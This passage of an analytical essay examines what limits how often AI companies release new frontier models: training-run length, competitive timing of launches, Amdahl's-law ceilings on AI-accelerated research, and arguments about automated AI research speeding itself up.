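Training runs can also overlap with post-training and with each other, so a long run doesn't necessarily mean a long wait between releases. Anthropic had finished several models that it hadn't released, which suggests that it wasn't always waiting for its next run to end.

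The training run therefore limits how soon a particular base model can come out. It limits how often new base models appear only if the company trains them one at a time, which may be true of OpenAI in 2026. The training run doesn't explain the yearly spacing of whole-number generations.

### Choosing a date with rivals in mind

Companies may also pick a release date first and then decide how much work to fit in before it. The best-documented example is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI launched on December 11, 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had prompted Altman to issue a "code red" and delay several other projects. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week*, OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December but brought it forward. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* adds that some employees reportedly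 asked for more time to improve it.

OpenAI denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3. Its executives said the company had worked on the model for "many months" and was developing several releases at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff supports the claim that work took many months, because it falls 79 days before Google announced Gemini 3.

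Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have built the model before Gemini 3 came out and then launched it sooner in response. If it had planned the release for later in December, it moved the date by 20 days at most. During those days, the binding constraint was the date OpenAI chose, and post-training had to be finished by then.

Other launches came so close together that companies may have timed them around their rivals' releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex minutes after Anthropic released its own coding model (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*). GPT-5.5 came one week after Anthropic's latest model. GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same day (Platformer, *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*).

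Some of this would happen by chance. Segreto's count has Anthropic launching a model every 29 days on average in the first half of 2026. If the two companies chose dates independently, the probability that Anthropic had launched something in the seven days before a given OpenAI release would be

$$1 - e^{-7/29} \approx 21\%$$

Each OpenAI release had about a 3% chance of falling on the same day as an Anthropic launch by coincidence. OpenAI made seven numbered releases from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra, counting GPT-6.1 Sol, so the chance of at least one such match was roughly 21%. Launches minutes apart are stronger evidence of deliberate timing, unless both companies prefer the same hour, while launches a week apart are very weak evidence of it.

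*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that companies now release models in a wave around the Lunar New Year. It lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0, Zhipu's GLM-5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released within six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI each averaged more than one release every six weeks that year, so it isn't surprising that both are on the list. The holiday is a more plausible explanation for the Chinese releases, since people in China use online services heavily during it, but a pattern seen in one or two years could easily be a coincidence.

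Competition doesn't always push companies to hurry. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that customers pay for a whole service, including tools, support and contracts, and that switching suppliers takes time and money. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the share of traffic going to closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 62% to 23% between January and July 2026, but usage of those models almost tripled. A company in that position can probably release a model a few weeks late without much harm, although the falling share gives it some reason to worry.

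Companies can also choose who gets a model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview as a move in a game between defenders and attackers of computer systems. If only defenders get the new model, attackers are left one generation behind. In this analysis, the benefit depends more on the gap between the two sides' models than on how capable the models are. This kind of delay in general release has little to do with how long training took.

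In documented cases, competition moved a release date by a few weeks, so it can't account for a year between generations. It may matter more before training begins. If market pressure led OpenAI to choose a smaller training run for GPT-5, as Transformer argues, the planned release date partly determined the length of the run.

### How much AI could shorten the cycle

As the calculation for Anthropic showed, training runs take up a growing share of the cycle if AI speeds up only the other work. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole process can get.

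Suppose a generation takes twelve months, including a pretraining run fixed at three. If the other nine months of work become *s* times faster, the cycle takes

$$T = 3 + \frac{9}{s}\ \text{months}$$

| Other work becomes | Length of cycle | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 7.5 months | 1.6 times |
| 10 times faster | 3.9 months | 3.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 3.1 months | 3.9 times |
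| instant | 3 months | 4 times |

The first tenfold improvement saves about eight months, and the next saves less than one. The overall speedup can't exceed fourfold because three of the original twelve months are fixed.

That ceiling varies between the cases above. For GPT-4, pretraining filled so little of the interval that the ceiling is 10 or 11. For Grok 3, pretraining filled 40 to 43% of the development time, so the ceiling is about 2.4. But AI researchers can't easily speed up construction either. If construction and pretraining had both taken the same time, making everything else instant would have sped up Grok 3's release by a factor of less than 1.2.

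*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* applies this kind of objection to AI 2027, a widely discussed forecast of very rapid AI progress. A related exchange, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, includes the concession that an AI with superhuman judgement could choose better experiments and so need fewer. Running fewer experiments would shorten the preparation but not the final run.

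### Ways around the ceiling

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that training runs would slow an acceleration but not stop it. It points out that a developer can use better training methods to shorten a run instead of training a more capable model. If methods become twice as efficient, an equally capable model needs half the compute, so the three-month run takes six weeks. With the other work ten times faster, the cycle falls from 3.9 months to 2.4, which is five times faster than the original 12 months. The developer gives up the extra capability of a full-length run.

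Forethought estimates how much the need to retrain would slow progress once AI does all AI research. In its median case, software quality has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises that to about six, because the developer uses one extra doubling to shorten the training run. In a much more aggressive case, retraining raises the number from one to two. Retraining would therefore slow a sudden acceleration much more than a gradual one.

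A second, less reassuring calculation in the same note starts with a fully automated research programme and follows it until its modelled capabilities grow without limit, which stands in for whatever real limit they would reach. In one version, this takes 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. The results differ from the earlier six-doublings estimate because that estimate assumes developers have already been shortening their runs for some time, while the 16-month case starts with runs as long as today's.

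The known dates fit the 100-day case better. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 all trained for between 78 and 130 days, with no sign that runs were getting shorter. But those dates go no later than early 2025, and OpenAI's frequent new cutoffs in 2026 could come from shorter runs. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in its methods.

A company can also release models closer together by overlapping training runs. With two clusters, it could start a three-month run every six weeks and finish base models at the same rate, which would raise the maximum from four releases a year to eight. Splitting a single cluster in half doesn't help, because each run then takes about six months and the company still finishes one every three months on average.

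Overlap also prevents researchers from using each model to design the next. If the second run starts when the first is half finished, they can use the first model to design the third but not the second. A company with two clusters could complete eight base models in a year, but a chain in which each model helps to design the next would contain no more than four. This matters most for the argument that AI will speed up its own development, which depends on such a chain.

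Developers can also improve a model without a new pretraining run. Better prompts, tools and ways of running the model can take effect almost at once, and Forethought thinks these gains could allow very fast progress. Reinforcement learning takes longer, partly because each attempt at a task takes time. If a training run needed 300 updates in a row, and each waited for a 93-minute attempt, the median for software tasks, the run would take about 19 days however many chips the company had. Developers can reduce the wait by starting new attempts before the old ones finish.

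Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that automated research could accelerate itself enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment about an AI company that has the same total compute as today's leaders but fewer researchers and much less time. Most people would expect this company to make less progress. If so, a company whose researchers work much faster than people should make more progress, even with no extra chips.

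Epoch AI has raised a more basic difficulty with standard models of self-improving AI, which are built on the assumption that more researchers can always do more useful work at the same time. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the last unless the chips are also faster. Epoch AI doesn't claim that this would prevent a rapid acceleration, because better tools could let researchers divide up more of the work, and nobody has measured how quickly those tools improve.
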